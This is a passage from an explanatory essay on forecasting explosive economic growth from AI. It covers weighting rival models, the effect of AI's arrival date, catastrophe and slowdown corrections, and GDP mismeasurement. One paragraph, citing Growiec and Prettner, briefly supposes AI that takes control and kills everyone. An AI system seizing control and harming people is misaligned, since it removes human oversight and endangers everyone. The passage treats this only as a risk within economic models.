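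Researchers can still justify the weights before the new regime arrives by testing parts of a model separately, such as how easily machines replace workers or how fast robot factories can expand. They can also compare the models' predictions for the next few years with actual growth. Suppose an explosive-growth model has a weight of 10 percent and gives a 30 percent chance that US growth will exceed 5 percent in at least one year by 2030, while its rival gives a 3 percent chance. The first model's weight would rise to 53 percent if that happened, but fall only to 7 percent if it didn't.

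### Models that predict infinity

A model with a tiny weight can also have far too much influence on a combined forecast. If a forecaster gives even a one-in-a-million weight to a model in which output becomes infinite, mean output is infinite whatever the other models predict. The same weight adds at most one in a million to the probability of explosive growth, so pooling the models' probabilities is much safer than pooling their forecasts of mean output.

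Replacing infinity with a ceiling makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends heavily on the ceiling, which nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand. With a weight of 1 percent on such a model, a ceiling of a thousand times today's output adds 10 times today's output to the mean, and a ceiling of a million times adds 10,000 times.

The feedback the model describes may deserve some weight in a forecast even if its prediction of infinite output doesn't. A forecaster might see a 5 percent chance that output, machines and technology reinforce one another as the equations describe and, if they do, a 40 percent chance that some limit stops this before growth reaches 30 percent. The model would then add 3 percentage points to the probability of explosive growth. Accepting the model's near-certainty of infinite output would add about 5 points, but would treat a known flaw in the equations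 as evidence for the forecast.

### When early AI goes with stronger effects

Combining an AI timeline with a single conditional probability assumes that AI's effect on growth doesn't depend on when it arrives. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and another 40 percent chance of arriving between 2041 and 2090, and that growth takes ten years to respond. On average, AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing explosive growth. Only the last two rows of this table make that chance depend on the arrival date:

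| Chance that explosive growth follows | Explosive growth by 2050 | Explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% for early and late arrival | 16% | 32% |
| 60% for early arrival, 20% for late | 24% | 32% |
| 20% for early arrival, 60% for late | 8% | 32% |

The probability for 2050 triples between the last row and the one above it, although both rows use the same AI timeline and average effect. The probability for 2100 does not change.

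AI that arrives early might also have stronger effects, because if AI research turns out to be easier than expected, AI will come sooner and probably keep improving quickly afterwards. But early AI might be good only at desk work, and it would have fewer robots, chips and power stations to work with than AI that arrived in 2070, after people had spent decades building them. The ease of research seems to matter more for the eventual size of the boom, and these limits for how soon it starts, but there is little direct evidence on either.

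Karger and colleagues found that economists who gave rapid AI progress an above-average chance also forecast slightly higher overall growth. This doesn't establish whether timing and effect are related, because anyone who expects rapid progress to raise growth at all should forecast more growth the more likely they think rapid progress is, even if the two are independent.

Dependence between AI's timing and its effect on growth matters still more for mean output, because an early boom has longer to compound. Suppose AI arrives after either 5 or 15 years, with even odds, and annual growth then jumps from 3 percent to either 5 or 30 percent, also with even odds. If timing and effect are independent, mean output rises 62-fold over 25 years. It rises 111-fold if early AI always brings the faster growth and late AI the slower, but only 12-fold if the reverse is true, even though the chance of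 30 percent growth is 50 percent in all three cases.

A forecaster makes a related error by taking the timeline from one group and the effect from another. Suppose one person gives AI a 90 percent chance of arriving and an 80 percent chance of causing explosive growth if it does, while another gives 30 and 10 percent. Their overall probabilities are 72 and 3 percent, which average 37.5 percent. Multiplying their average timeline by their average effect gives 27 percent. If they swapped their views on the effect, their overall probabilities would average 16.5 percent, but the product of the averages would still be 27 percent.

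### Catastrophe and deliberate slowdown

Many growth forecasts leave out catastrophes, and the size of the correction depends on which futures a catastrophe would replace. If there is a 10 percent chance of a collapse whose causes are unrelated to those of explosive growth, the 2021 tree's estimate falls from 28 percent to 25 percent. If the collapse would happen only in futures that would otherwise have had explosive growth, the estimate falls to 18 percent. Powerful AI could cause either outcome, so the correct estimate is probably closer to 18 percent if AI is the main danger.

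Growiec and Prettner consider cases where AI kills everyone as soon as it takes control and cases where it does so later. A boom that ended in extinction after 15 years would still count as explosive growth, so the probability of explosive growth can't be read as the probability of a good outcome. If machines kept producing for one another after people died out, output per person would be meaningless.

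A deliberate slowdown delays some booms and may prevent others. In the example with independent timing, if governments have a 25 percent chance of delaying AGI by 20 years, the probability of explosive growth falls from 16 to 12 percent by 2050, but only from 32 to about 30 percent by 2100. A 25 percent chance of a permanent ban would instead lower the 2100 figure to 24 percent. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity, with realistic risk aversion, might choose not to build such AI if the risk of extinction couldn't be removed. Real governments compete with one another, so a lasting ban would be much harder to achieve than in the model.

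Slowdowns are also most likely when AI looks most powerful, so they cut the upper tail more than an average delay would. A forecaster should correct timelines that assume no slowdown, but shouldn't subtract the same slowdown twice. Davidson, for example, already counted regulation among the possible bottlenecks in his tree.

### Growth that GDP doesn't measure

Even if AI transforms people's lives, GDP might not show it. GDP values goods at their market prices, so a free AI tutor adds little however much its students learn. When prices fall, measured growth also depends on which year's prices are used. Suppose AI services account for 2 percent of spending, their output rises tenfold in a year while their price falls by 90 percent, and everything else grows by 2 percent. The economy has grown by 20 percent at last year's prices but only 3.8 percent at this year's. American statisticians take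 the geometric mean of the two measures, which gives about 12 percent.

A forecaster can therefore believe, without contradiction, that AI will make life better at an explosive rate and that GDP growth will be far below 30 percent. If explosive growth has a 28 percent chance by some ideal measure, and official statistics would miss it in a fifth of those cases, the chance that official GWP growth is explosive is about 22 percent. The other 6 points shift to slower official growth, even though the AI and its benefits are the same.

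GDP can also make people look better off than they are, because it counts new machines as output, including machines used only to make more machines. If consumption made up three-quarters of the economy and grew by 3 percent in a year while investment more than doubled, total growth would reach 30 percent, but households would notice almost nothing.
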